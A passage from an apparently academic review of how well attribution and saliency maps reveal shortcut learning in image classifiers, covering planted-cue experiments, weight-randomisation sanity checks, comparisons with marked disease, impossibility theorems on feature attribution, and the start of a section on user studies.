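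The scale is also hard to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues treat scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high, because two random images normally score close to 0. But in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) applied the same measures to heatmaps of pure noise, which scored 0.965 on the known-cue measure and 0.996 on two of the others.

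The formula for SSIM suggests how both results can be right. For two small patches $a$ and $b$ with the same average brightness, it reduces to

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\sigma_{ab} + c}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c}$$

where $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ are the variances of the pixel values, $\sigma_{ab}$ is their covariance, and $c$ is a small constant, usually 0.0009 for values between 0 and 1. Two unrelated patches of noise have a covariance of about 0. If the standard deviation of each is 0.3, the score is 0.0009/0.1809, or 0.005. If it is 0.01, the score is 0.0009/0.0011, or 0.82. Faint maps can thus look similar to the index simply because both are almost blank. The comparison between models that rely on the tag and models that do not is therefore more informative than any single score.

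### Images without the cue

The unknown-cue measure simulates a developer who does not know about the tag and looks only at images without it. If the two models' maps look alike on these images, the developer cannot use them to detect the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods fail this test for the tag and the stripes.

The similarity scores support this only for guided backpropagation, whose score of 0.75 indicates that its maps hardly changed between the two models. The other three methods scored 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity on the researchers' own scale, so by that standard their maps did differ.

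The difference is meaningful only if it is larger than the difference between the maps of two normal models. If those maps also score about 0.37, the difference comes from the random seed and is not evidence of the tag. A score of 0.8 would mean that the maps contain some evidence of the tag. The appendix doesn't report this comparison, although the researchers had trained the models they needed for it. Even a real difference might not help a developer who has no second model for comparison.

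The measure also does not distinguish between not knowing about a cue and never seeing it. The researchers who found the copyright tag did not know about it at first, but about a fifth of the horse pictures contained one, so they could come across it by looking at attribution maps.

A map can highlight the place where a cue would be even when the cue is absent. In a demonstration in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a network learned to distinguish cars from cats after a small white square was added to the top left corner of every training picture of a car. The strongest point of the saliency map was in that corner for 96% of test images with the square and 56% of those without it. For Grad-CAM, the figures were 100% and 92%. With only two classes, an empty corner is evidence for "cat", so highlighting it can be correct. The tag on the hand X-rays marked one class out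 of five, so its absence was much less informative.

### Telling models apart by their maps

To account for variation between random seeds, Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 models that relied on a planted cue and 100 that did not. They made integrated-gradients maps from each model and trained a separate classifier to tell from a map whether its model relied on the cue. The *Explainer Divergence Score* (EDS) is this classifier's accuracy on maps from 60 models it had not seen, where guessing would give 50%.

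The images were computer-drawn shapes from the dSprites and 3dshapes datasets. The cues were a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole image. The "other classes" columns include only images without the cue, from classes that never had it in training.

| Cue | dSprites, all images | dSprites, other classes | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
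| Stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

Maps can therefore contain a lot of information about a model's reliance on a cue, even when the cue is absent from the image. Cardozo and colleagues add that a person looking at these maps would often see nothing unusual, so their result is consistent with the claim that the maps fail to warn people.

The result is also less useful in practice than the accuracies suggest. The second classifier learned from 140 models whose status the researchers knew, all with the same cue, so a developer who could train it would already know which cue to look for.

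It is also unclear what the classifier detected. Cardozo and colleagues tested it on artificial maps that highlighted the stripe or the shape exactly as an ideal method would. On images from other classes without the stripe, its accuracy was 49.2%, because ideal maps from the two groups of models look the same there. On real maps of 3dshapes images, its accuracy was nearly 100%. The classifier probably recognised some side effect of training a model with the cue, such as a different response to ordinary shapes.

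### Cues without a clear outline

Blur was much harder to detect than the tag. On hand X-rays, the four methods had known-cue scores of 0.65 to 0.81 for the tag but only 0.13 to 0.21 for blur. Blur scores were also low for knees (0.13 to 0.31) and dogs (0.29 to 0.35).

However, another table in the appendix casts doubt on the figures for hands. It gives 0.70, 0.84, 0.49 and 0.92 for the blur, in a row whose label the researchers do not define. In the corresponding table for the tag, the same row roughly matches the known-cue scores. If the row shows the same measure, the two sets of results for the blur contradict each other.

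Zhou and colleagues offer independent evidence. They trained 100 models to distinguish similar bird species with random labels, and planted a blur, a change in brightness, a shift in hue, pixel noise or a watermark. In the 70% of models with a test accuracy above 95%, almost all the attribution should have fallen on the area that the cue changed. They measured the share as

$$\text{Attr\%} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{cue area}} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

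where $s_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$. None of the five methods they tested (gradient maps, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) came consistently close to 100%, and how well a method did depended on the cue. *SHAP*, which did best, gives each part of an image its average effect on the score when it joins different combinations of the other parts. It placed 69% of the attribution in areas that covered 40% of the image on average. A random map would have placed about 40% there.

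Unlike an SSIM score, this measure has a clear meaning, but it does not measure how often people would miss the shortcut. A person might still notice the watermark immediately from a map that places 69% of its attribution there.

### Chest X-rays with different amounts of contamination

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. They added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted obstruction at the bottom to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training images. The cue appeared in the test images at the same rate. As it became more common, the AUC rose to almost 1, so relying on the shortcut raised the test score.

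The main measure was the share of the cue's pixels that a method ranked among the top 10% of all pixels. If a tag covers 500 pixels and 400 of them are in the top 10%, the score is 0.8. A cue that covers more than 10% of the image can't score 1, even on a perfect map. If it covers 20%, the highest possible score is 0.5.

SHAP did extremely well on the tag but poorly on the bright lines. It assigns importance to whole segments of the image, and a small tag is likely to fit inside one of them. *Attri-Net* gave the most balanced results. This network first produces a map for each disease and then bases its diagnosis on these maps, but the developer has to choose this design before training.

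Gradient-based methods did poorly. Guided backpropagation gave similar scores whether or not the training images had contained the cue, which Sun and colleagues take as a sign that it does not respond to whether the model relies on the cue. However, they scored only images in which adding the cue changed the diagnosis. If they also applied this rule to the networks trained without the cue, those networks' predictions on the scored images did depend on the cue, so the similar scores are weaker evidence of false alarms.

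Sun and colleagues recommend SHAP for checking an existing network. Zhou and colleagues' good result with SHAP for the tag agrees with this recommendation. Guided backpropagation had a high known-cue score in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment, but it also had the highest false-alarm scores there, so its result does not contradict the recommendation.

### A watermark that carried no information

False alarms were the main subject of Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*. They took 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and made three training sets with a translucent watermark. In the first, the watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it said nothing about the animal. The third had no watermarks. The AUCs were as follows:

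| Watermark in training | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark on half of each | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| On half of each | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| None | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The AUC of the models in the top row fell sharply when the watermark stopped predicting the animal, which confirms that they relied on it. The researchers then made attribution maps with deconvolution, integrated gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP, and the ε and αβ variants of LRP. They divided the average attribution per pixel in the watermarked area by the average over the whole image, ignoring the sign of each value.

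For all the training sets, the ratio was about 2 on test images with a watermark and about 1 on those without. Whether the test image had a watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the model had learned to use the watermark or was one for which it was uninformative explained at most 3%. The ratio was higher for the models that used the watermark, but the difference was far too small to see on a single map.

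Clark and colleagues also trained models on the same pictures with the pixel values reversed, so that dark areas had high values. A watermark then lowered the ratio for ε-LRP and the SHAP variant instead of raising it. This suggests these maps partly reflected how the computer stores brightness. In a second experiment, they darkened or brightened whole images. For four of the five methods, the attribution followed the brightness of the test image, whether or not brightness had predicted the class in training. Only deconvolution responded to brightness mainly in the models that had learned to use it.

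Clark and colleagues used the same LRP settings as the copyright tag study, and they question whether that study's map revealed what the classifier had learned. The edited horse photographs still show that the classifier relied on the tag. The study's maps also did more than pick out conspicuous details, because the deep network's map of the same photograph highlighted the horse. However, this comparison is not exact because the two classifiers needed different forms of LRP.

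Some of the attribution in Clark and colleagues' experiment may also have reflected a real effect of the watermark. Models that had never seen a watermark scored 0.898 on clean images but 0.847 when most of the dog images had one, so the unfamiliar watermark probably affected their output. The models trained with the watermark on half of each class provide a fairer comparison, since their scores hardly changed. The study also used only one kind of network, and its models probably relied less on the watermark than Adebayo and colleagues' models did on the tag.

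### Newer methods and models

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 combine many attribution maps or add another kind of evidence. In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025), researchers planted a watermark in a growing share of zebra pictures and trained models to tell zebras from horses. They ranked 12 image segments by LRP relevance and averaged the ranks over the test set. When 25% of the zebra training pictures had the watermark, its average rank was already about 2.3, but accuracy shifted by only 3.6%. When all of them had it, its average rank was about 1.5 and accuracy shifted by 50%.

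This is encouraging, because the copyright tag appeared in about 20% of the horse pictures. But Clark and colleagues' results suggest that a watermark might rank high in any model, so the informative measure is how much higher it ranks than in a model trained without one.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides the images into blocks, ranks the blocks by attribution, and uses statistical tests to compare the average rankings of three models. A conspicuous block that ranks high in all three models would not show up as a difference between them.

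*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) tested two ResNets and a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of pieces. Its method is designed to identify the training images behind an error and highlight the pixels in them that mattered. As a planted patch became more common in training, a growing share of the highest-ranked pixels lay inside it. The maps therefore varied with the strength of the shortcut, which a test at a single frequency could not have shown.

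*Hide and Seek* (2026) planted a coloured block in 0% to 100% of each class's training images and measured attribution to real features of the objects rather than to the block. If an attribution method is faithful, attribution to those features should fall along with the model's accuracy on images without the block. The test works even for a method that cannot show the block itself.

### Results by type of cue

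The table sorts the findings by whether the cue has a visible outline and whether the images under inspection contain it.

| Situation | More favourable results | Less favourable results |
|---|---|---|
| Visible cue, present, model relies on it | SHAP on tags and Attri-Net overall (Sun and colleagues); all four methods on tags (Adebayo and colleagues) | SHAP on bright lines (Sun and colleagues) |
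| Visible cue, present, model does not rely on it | Slightly less attribution than in models that do (Clark and colleagues) | Guided backpropagation (Adebayo and colleagues); all five methods highlight the watermark (Clark and colleagues) |
| Visible cue, absent from the image | Grad-CAM with two classes (*Introduction to Computer Vision*); a classifier trained on maps (Cardozo and colleagues) | Guided backpropagation (Adebayo and colleagues) |
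| Diffuse cue, model relies on it | A classifier trained on maps, for noise (Cardozo and colleagues); deconvolution, for brightness (Clark and colleagues) | All four methods on blur, with conflicting figures for hands (Adebayo and colleagues) |

Knowing about the cue mainly helps the developer choose which images to inspect and which class's score to explain. Adebayo and colleagues advise making the map for an image that contains the suspected cue and for the class that the cue predicts. In their tests with people, SmoothGrad maps were ineffective even when participants knew about the cue in advance. A developer who suspects a cue and can add it to images can also calculate the spurious score directly, and does not need a map to establish that the model relies on the cue.

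### How closely planted cues resemble natural ones

A tag pasted in a fixed position looks much like the metal tokens and laterality markers on real X-rays, and Sun and colleagues modelled their obstruction on a flaw they had seen in many real images. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) covers a wider range of shortcuts using pictures of clothes. A coloured square represents markers beside skin lesions, a matching background represents scenery such as the water under boats, and a colour cast over the whole image represents differences between hospitals or cameras.

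Planted cues are usually simpler than these natural ones. They tend to look the same in every image and to be unrelated to anything else in it, whereas the copyright tags differed between pictures, and the patient and hospital variables in the hip X-rays were related to each other. An outline left by brain-scan software or a patient's raised shoulders would be hard to paste on. Experiments with planted cues therefore provide little evidence about shortcuts that are mixed with real signs of disease.

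A conspicuous planted cue can make an attribution method look better or worse. Clark and colleagues warn that such a cue can overstate the performance of a method that highlights anything conspicuous, because the map looks right for the wrong reason. They call for planted cues that blend into the image. But a conspicuous cue produces more false alarms in models that ignore it, so a faint natural cue might cause fewer.

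*ICON decomposition* (2026) combines natural and planted cues in one experiment. It examines seven natural artefacts, including rulers (260 images) and plasters (184), in a collection of 25,331 skin images. The researchers leave out the 795 images that show a real microscope lens and add an artificial lens and an artificial timestamp to some of the others. They make the two artificial cues occur together more often, raising their correlation from 0.32 to 0.95. As the correlation rises, it becomes harder for a method to tell which of the two the model relies on, a problem that does not arise when only one tag is planted.

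## Tests and theorems on what attribution maps show

Experiments with planted shortcuts cover only cues that someone can add to an image. Researchers have also examined attribution maps of classifiers without planted shortcuts. Some randomised a classifier's weights to see whether its maps changed, and some compared maps with radiologists' outlines of disease. Others proved that certain kinds of map cannot be used to answer certain questions about a classifier.

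### Randomising the weights

A classifier stores what it has learned in its weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) therefore reasoned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an attribution map should change when random numbers replace the weights. A map that stays the same cannot reveal a shortcut, because it would look the same if the classifier had never learned one.

The researchers randomised the weights of Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, in 17 steps from the output layer down to the input, and made new maps after each step. They repeated the test on smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes).

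| Method | After randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient, Grad-CAM | The maps changed |
| Guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM | The maps hardly changed |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | The signs changed, but the object stayed visible |

*Gradient times input* multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map.

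The result in the last row depends on how one compares the maps. A *rank correlation* of 1 means two maps rank the pixels in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. For integrated gradients on Inception v3, the correlation fell to about 0 almost as soon as the researchers randomized the top layers. When they ignored the signs of the attribution values, the correlation stayed higher, and a person could still make out the bird from the original photograph in the map.

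The bird stays visible because these methods multiply by the pixel values. An MNIST background pixel is 0, so its attribution is 0 whatever the gradient. Adebayo and colleagues note that in ReLU networks without constant terms, ε-LRP gives the same map as gradient times input. This may be why the ε-LRP maps in Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment followed the brightness of the image.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks to more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled labels. These networks had memorised the labels and could only guess on new images. Their guided backpropagation maps still gave positive relevance to most of a digit, so a person could easily have mistaken them for maps of a working classifier.

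Guided backpropagation maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier. Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance using a network with a single 3 by 3 filter. Each pixel's gradient depends on which of the nine filter positions around it are active. In a plain area, the same positions are active around every pixel, so the gradient is the same everywhere. At an edge, different positions are active, so the gradient changes and the edge shows up on the map.

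An attribution method that behaves like an edge detector would highlight a copyright tag even if the classifier ignored it, because lettering on a plain background is full of edges. It would highlight the tag just as strongly after a developer had removed the shortcut. This fits the high false-alarm score of guided backpropagation in later experiments with planted tags by Adebayo and colleagues. Such a method would also miss cues without edges, such as a scanner's effect on contrast.

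### Whether the test is fair to the maps

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images may explain these results. An MNIST image contains only a digit, and even a random network may respond to it. The correct map would then highlight the digit before and after randomising, so the similarity could not be used to judge the method. ImageNet photographs, which often show one centred object, could have the same effect.

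They propose averaging the difference between the two maps over several tasks that use the same image:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,P(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $S(x; M)$ is the map of model $M$ for image $x$, $M_t$ is a model trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random model. The original test uses only ordinary tasks, such as naming the digit.

For a less ordinary task, Yona and Greenfeld deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whether a digit was complete. Guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained and the random network. In another experiment, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to identify the digit and another the added shape, each with 99% accuracy. Gradient maps and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that each network had been trained to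 identify.

They also joined pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label each pair by the photograph from the first group of classes, which included espresso. This network's maps highlighted only the espresso, while the maps of two networks without this training highlighted both photographs.

These tasks resemble a search for shortcuts more than the original test does, because a developer looking for a shortcut also wants to know which of two things in a picture the classifier uses. They show that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned, but the evidence is mainly example maps judged by eye. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that passing the test is too weak a requirement to help anyone choose between methods, without concluding that guided backpropagation is reliable.

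### Noise and the layers below

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, also found that a map can do well on the test by being noisy. When researchers compare maps by structural similarity, unrelated patches of strong noise score close to 0, so a program that ignored the classifier and printed random dots would get an excellent result. Binder and colleagues suspect that gradient maps do well partly for this reason, since gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise.

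The other problem is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no weights above them can make the lake affect the output, and a faithful map should leave it blank before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues kept a VGG-16 network unchanged up to layer 12 and randomised the rest. The LRP maps still highlighted faces, hats and the outline of a fish, and still did not highlight the lake or the grass.

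Features that are strongly active in the lower layers also tend to keep their influence. Suppose a neuron with random weights has two equally large groups of inputs, and the inputs in one group are ten times as strong as those in the other. According to a theorem in the paper, when the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's exceeds it only about 3% of the time. A map that still highlights the strong group after the weights are randomised may therefore be right.

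Some networks' outputs barely change when one layer is randomised. ResNets, for example, have *skip connections*, which carry a signal past a layer unaltered. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores, so the attribution map should have stayed similar too.

Another test compared the methods by blurring the 30 regions that each map ranked highest in each of 1,000 ImageNet images. Blurring the regions chosen by guided backpropagation or several forms of LRP lowered the classifiers' scores more than blurring those chosen by gradient maps, gradient times input or integrated gradients. This ranking was nearly the opposite of the randomisation test's.

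This result has its own weaknesses. Binder and several of his co-authors had helped to develop LRP. They acknowledge that partly blurred images don't look like real ones, and that altering the images in another way would give different scores. Blurring also removes the most information from areas with fine detail, which may favour methods that highlight edges.

Binder and colleagues still accept that a map should change when the classifier's behaviour changes. They recommend using the randomisation test only to check whether a map responds to the weights at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

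### How researchers use the test now

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) describes two repaired versions of the randomisation test. The first averages over noisy copies to reduce the effect of noise. The second randomises all the weights and measures how much more complex the map becomes, instead of comparing two maps directly. Hedström (2023) reports in an earlier paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited*, that these repairs made the results more reliable.

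The original idea is still used. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, lists it among the measures of faithfulness. A reporting checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls for the result of at least one randomisation test, a measure of faithfulness and a measure of stability. It also advises against basing strong claims about a particular model on a method that hardly responds to the model's weights.

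A result in *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) illustrates why the advice matters even if Binder and colleagues are right. The paper proposed a variant of LRP called SplitLRP and randomised the last three layers of a VGG-16 network. The SplitLRP maps from before and after randomisation had a rank correlation of about 1.00. The intact lower layers can explain some of the similarity, but a correlation this high means the maps contained almost no information about the last three layers.

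The difference between a classifier with a shortcut and one without it may lie in those layers. Two networks could both detect lettering in their lower layers, but with the lettering raising the horse score in only one. Deep feature reweighting corrects a shortcut by retraining only the last layer, so a SplitLRP map would probably look the same before and after.

### Comparing maps with marked disease

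In medicine, researchers often judge a map by whether it highlights the disease. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) compared eight attribution methods with localisation networks, which learn from images with the abnormal area marked. Each method failed at least one of the study's criteria, and all eight located abnormalities less well than the localisation networks did.

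The comparison favours the localisation networks because they were trained for exactly this task. It supports Arun and colleagues' practical advice to use such a network when the aim is to find the abnormality, but it is weaker evidence of whether the maps correctly showed what the classifiers used.

Most of the methods also did worse on repeatability and reproducibility, which measure how consistent the maps are when researchers train another network for the same task. In a search for shortcuts, the maps might therefore highlight a marker for one network but not for another. The difference could be an error in the maps, or it could be accurate, since networks with equal test scores can rely on different cues.

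Some recent results are much better. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* compares Grad-CAM maps of 912 CT images with radiologists' outlines of the lesions. The average *intersection over union*, the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover, was 0.72. Two 100-pixel regions that share 84 pixels have about this value. The strongest point of the map lay inside the lesion in 91% of images. The network missed the lesion or highlighted it too weakly in only three to five images, mostly when the lesion was very small or faint.

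The 91% is far above the 27% that Akter and colleagues found after ordinary training. But the two projects used different images and networks, so a developer cannot use either figure to predict how Grad-CAM will perform elsewhere.

When an attribution map highlights something other than the disease, either the map or the model may be at fault. Suppose a pneumonia detector's map highlights a metal token beside the shoulder. If the detector actually uses the lungs, the map wrongly suggests a shortcut. If it uses the token, the map correctly exposes the shortcut, but a benchmark that rewards overlap with the lungs still gives it a low score. A high score is also ambiguous, because a map can wrongly highlight the lungs while the detector uses the token.

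Akter and colleagues' results by tumour type show how hard the two cases are to separate. These are the figures for two of the three types after ordinary training:

| Measure | Glioma | Pituitary tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest point inside the tumour | 24.98% | 7.13% |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Region removal score (higher is better) | 0.42 | 0.91 |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.81 | 0.43 |

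The pituitary maps rarely pointed to the tumour, but the deletion and region removal scores suggest they were more faithful than the glioma maps. One would expect this if the network recognised pituitary tumours by something else, such as the position of the slice, and the maps showed it correctly.

The deletion and insertion scores support opposite conclusions about the map. Perhaps the network stops predicting a pituitary tumour as soon as anything in the image changes, which would lower both scores regardless of the map. Removing pixels in random order would test this. If the prediction collapsed just as fast, the deletion score would be weak evidence about the map.

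Asking doctors to rate the maps leaves the same ambiguity. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps from a chest X-ray classifier. They found that 93% focused at least partly on the lungs or chest, and noted attention to visible artefacts in 9%. All 100 maps came from correctly labelled images, so the review left out the classifier's errors, where a misleading cue would be most likely to show. The nine maps with artefacts would be a good starting point for intervention tests.

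### A theorem about maps that add up

Integrated gradients and SHAP have two properties that many users find reassuring. They are *complete*, which means that the attributions $\Phi_j$ add up to the image's score minus the average score of the baseline:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\,f(X)$$

Here $\mu$ is the baseline, which can be one image or a collection of images. The attribution methods are also *linear*, meaning that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

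Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that these properties do not help with a basic question about a shortcut: does the output change when a feature, such as a pixel in a watermark, changes a little? They treat the answer as a diagnosis made from the attribution alone. Sensitivity is the probability of correctly saying that the output changes, and specificity is the probability of correctly saying that it does not, each for the least favourable model. For every complete and linear method, they show that

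$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Someone who ignores the map and flips a coin gets 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the baseline includes values of the feature outside the range of changes the user asks about. The second is that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption, but the set of all linear models does not.

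An example with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Let $t$ be the brightness of a tag, with $t = 1$ in the image and $t = 0$ in the baseline. Completeness then fixes the attribution at $f(1) - f(0)$, however $f$ behaves between $t = 0$ and $t = 1$.

| Model | Score at $t = 0$ | Score at $t = 0.5$ | Score at $t = 1$ | Attribution | Effect of slightly dimming the tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
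| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Score falls |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Score rises |

Each model is linear between these points. Models A and B get the same attribution, although only B responds to a small change. Model C responds just as strongly as B but gets an attribution of zero. A gradient map would distinguish all three. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients always show whether a model responds to a change if the range of changes is small enough, but they can fail for larger changes.

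The theorem covers the worst case, so it does not show how often maps mislead on the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of three datasets of small images: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For 20 test images from each dataset and ten pixels per image, they checked whether attributions could identify the pixels that most affected the output when their values were varied by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. Gradient maps, SmoothGrad and LIME did no better on images, though they sometimes did much better on tabular data.

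A search for shortcuts usually involves larger changes to many pixels at once. The theorem extends to groups of features, but a developer who wants to measure the effect of removing the whole tag can avoid its first assumption by using the same picture without the tag as the baseline. Only the tag's pixels then differ from the baseline, and with integrated gradients their attributions add up to exactly the change in the score. However, the developer can get the same number without attributions by running the classifier on both pictures and subtracting one score from the other.

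With an ordinary black baseline, the share of the score that integrated gradients assigns to the tag can differ from the effect of removing the tag. Suppose the score is the product $t \times h$, where $t$ and $h$ are the visible amounts of tag and horse. When both equal 1, integrated gradients assigns 0.5 to each, but removing the tag lowers the score from 1 to 0. The map would therefore understate the shortcut, though it would still show the tag.

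Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. Their method tries random values of a feature and reports a dependence if any of them changes the output by more than a chosen amount $\varepsilon$. It never reports a dependence that does not exist, and after $n$ runs it detects a real one with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

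where $\delta$ is the size of the range tested and $L$ is the fastest rate at which the output can change. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, five runs detect the dependence 92% of the time. The cost rises steeply with the number of features, and for ten pixels of a watermark Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs.

### A feature that only cancels noise

A map can correctly highlight a feature that tells us nothing about the label. Suppose that the label is $s$ and that the classifier receives two inputs:

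$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

The noise $n$ is unrelated to $s$, so $x_2$ alone carries no information about the label. But the perfect model is $f = x_1 - x_2$, because subtracting the noise leaves exactly $s$. Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a *suppressor*.

With $s = 1$ and $n = 2$, the inputs are $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 2$, and the output is 1. The gradient is 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$, so gradient times input gives 3 and −2. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero and the basic rule of LRP give the same scores. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 3, and setting $x_2$ to zero raises it by 2, so occlusion also gives 3 and −2. Changing the attribution method would not remove the relevance from $x_2$.

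The map is correct by the standard of faithfulness, because the model does use $x_2$. If we change $x_2$ from 2 to 0, the output rises from 1 to 3. A map that left $x_2$ blank would omit a feature the model uses. The mistake is to read relevance as a sign that the feature predicts the label.

In a medical image, $x_1$ might be the brightness of a patch of lung and $x_2$ the brightness of an empty corner. If the X-ray machine brightens some entire images, a good detector could use the corner to correct for it. A developer would see relevance in the corner and might suspect a shortcut. Editing the corner would change the output, so an intervention test would seem to confirm this.

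The corner would still not be a Clever Hans shortcut, because a shortcut has to predict the label in the dataset. The developer can check this by trying to predict the diagnosis from the corner alone, which would fail if the corner is a suppressor. In the pneumonia data, signs of the hospital would pass this check, since disease rates differed so much between hospitals.

A developer who mistook one for the other and trained the classifier to ignore the corner would make it worse, even on images from other hospitals with the same brightness problem. If $s$ and $n$ both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the best linear prediction from $x_1$ alone is $x_1/2$, which has an average squared error of 0.5, whereas the model with both inputs makes no error.

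### Features that occur together

Attribution methods can also make the opposite error and assign relevance to a feature the model does not use. Bilodeau and colleagues cite findings that one version of SHAP can give large attributions to completely irrelevant features. This version replaces hidden features with values that are likely given the visible ones. If most tagged pictures show horses, the tag makes a horse more likely, so the tag gets credit even in a classifier that uses only the horse. A search for shortcuts would then wrongly flag the tag.

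*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents an impossibility result showing that attributions with one number per feature fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It calls the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues unsurprising, on the grounds that one number per feature obviously cannot describe a very complicated model. This criticism seems partly unfair, since Bilodeau and colleagues also use simple counterexamples, such as piecewise linear models with a few pieces.

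*Sum-of-Parts* addresses this problem by giving one score to a whole group of features. This suits a copyright tag, whose pixels appear and disappear together. But the network has to learn the groups during training, so the method offers little help to someone examining a classifier that is already trained.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are closely correlated. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that the attributions add up to a required total.

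Suppose every tag comes with a pale border, and two equally accurate classifiers differ only in that one relies on the tag and the other on the border. A faithful ranking puts the tag first for one classifier and the border first for the other, so it is not stable. If the ranking stays the same, it is unfaithful to one of them, and if it ties the two cues, it is not complete. The proof was checked with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

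This matters most to someone who wants to say which features are important in general. A developer examining one finished classifier needs only a faithful map of it and can give up stability.

### Maps altered on purpose

Correlated pixels also let people hide a shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues cite two early demonstrations that people can manipulate attribution maps. Anders and colleagues object to penalising relevance because a network's maps can change while its predictions stay the same.

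A small invented model shows how. Its "horse" score is just the amount of tag in the picture, $t$. Two neighbouring pixels on the horse's flank, $h_1$ and $h_2$, have nearly the same value in every real photograph. The owner of the model changes the score to

$$f = t + 100\,(h_1 - h_2)$$

On real photographs, the added term is close to zero, so the predictions hardly change. But the gradient is now 100 and −100 for the two pixels on the horse and only 1 for the tag. On a map scaled to its strongest value, the horse is bright and the tag is almost invisible.

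The gradient map is mathematically correct, because changing $h_1$ without $h_2$ would greatly alter the score, but such a change doesn't occur in real photographs. Testing the map by altering single pixels would therefore support it even though it is misleading, while removing the tag from a photograph would expose the shortcut.

Hiding a shortcut this way matters when a company supplies both a model and the maps meant to show that the model is safe. An outside examiner would then need to run intervention tests on real images.

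## Studies of people who use attribution maps to judge models

Even a faithful attribution map reveals a shortcut only if the viewer notices it. Researchers have tested whether people do by showing them maps from a defective classifier, then asking whether they would trust the classifier, what it relies on or what it will predict next. The maps helped a great deal in some experiments and made little or no difference in others.

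### Wolves, huskies and snow

The best-known experiment comes from *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) chose 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 other photographs, the classifier labelled the animal "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour or pose.

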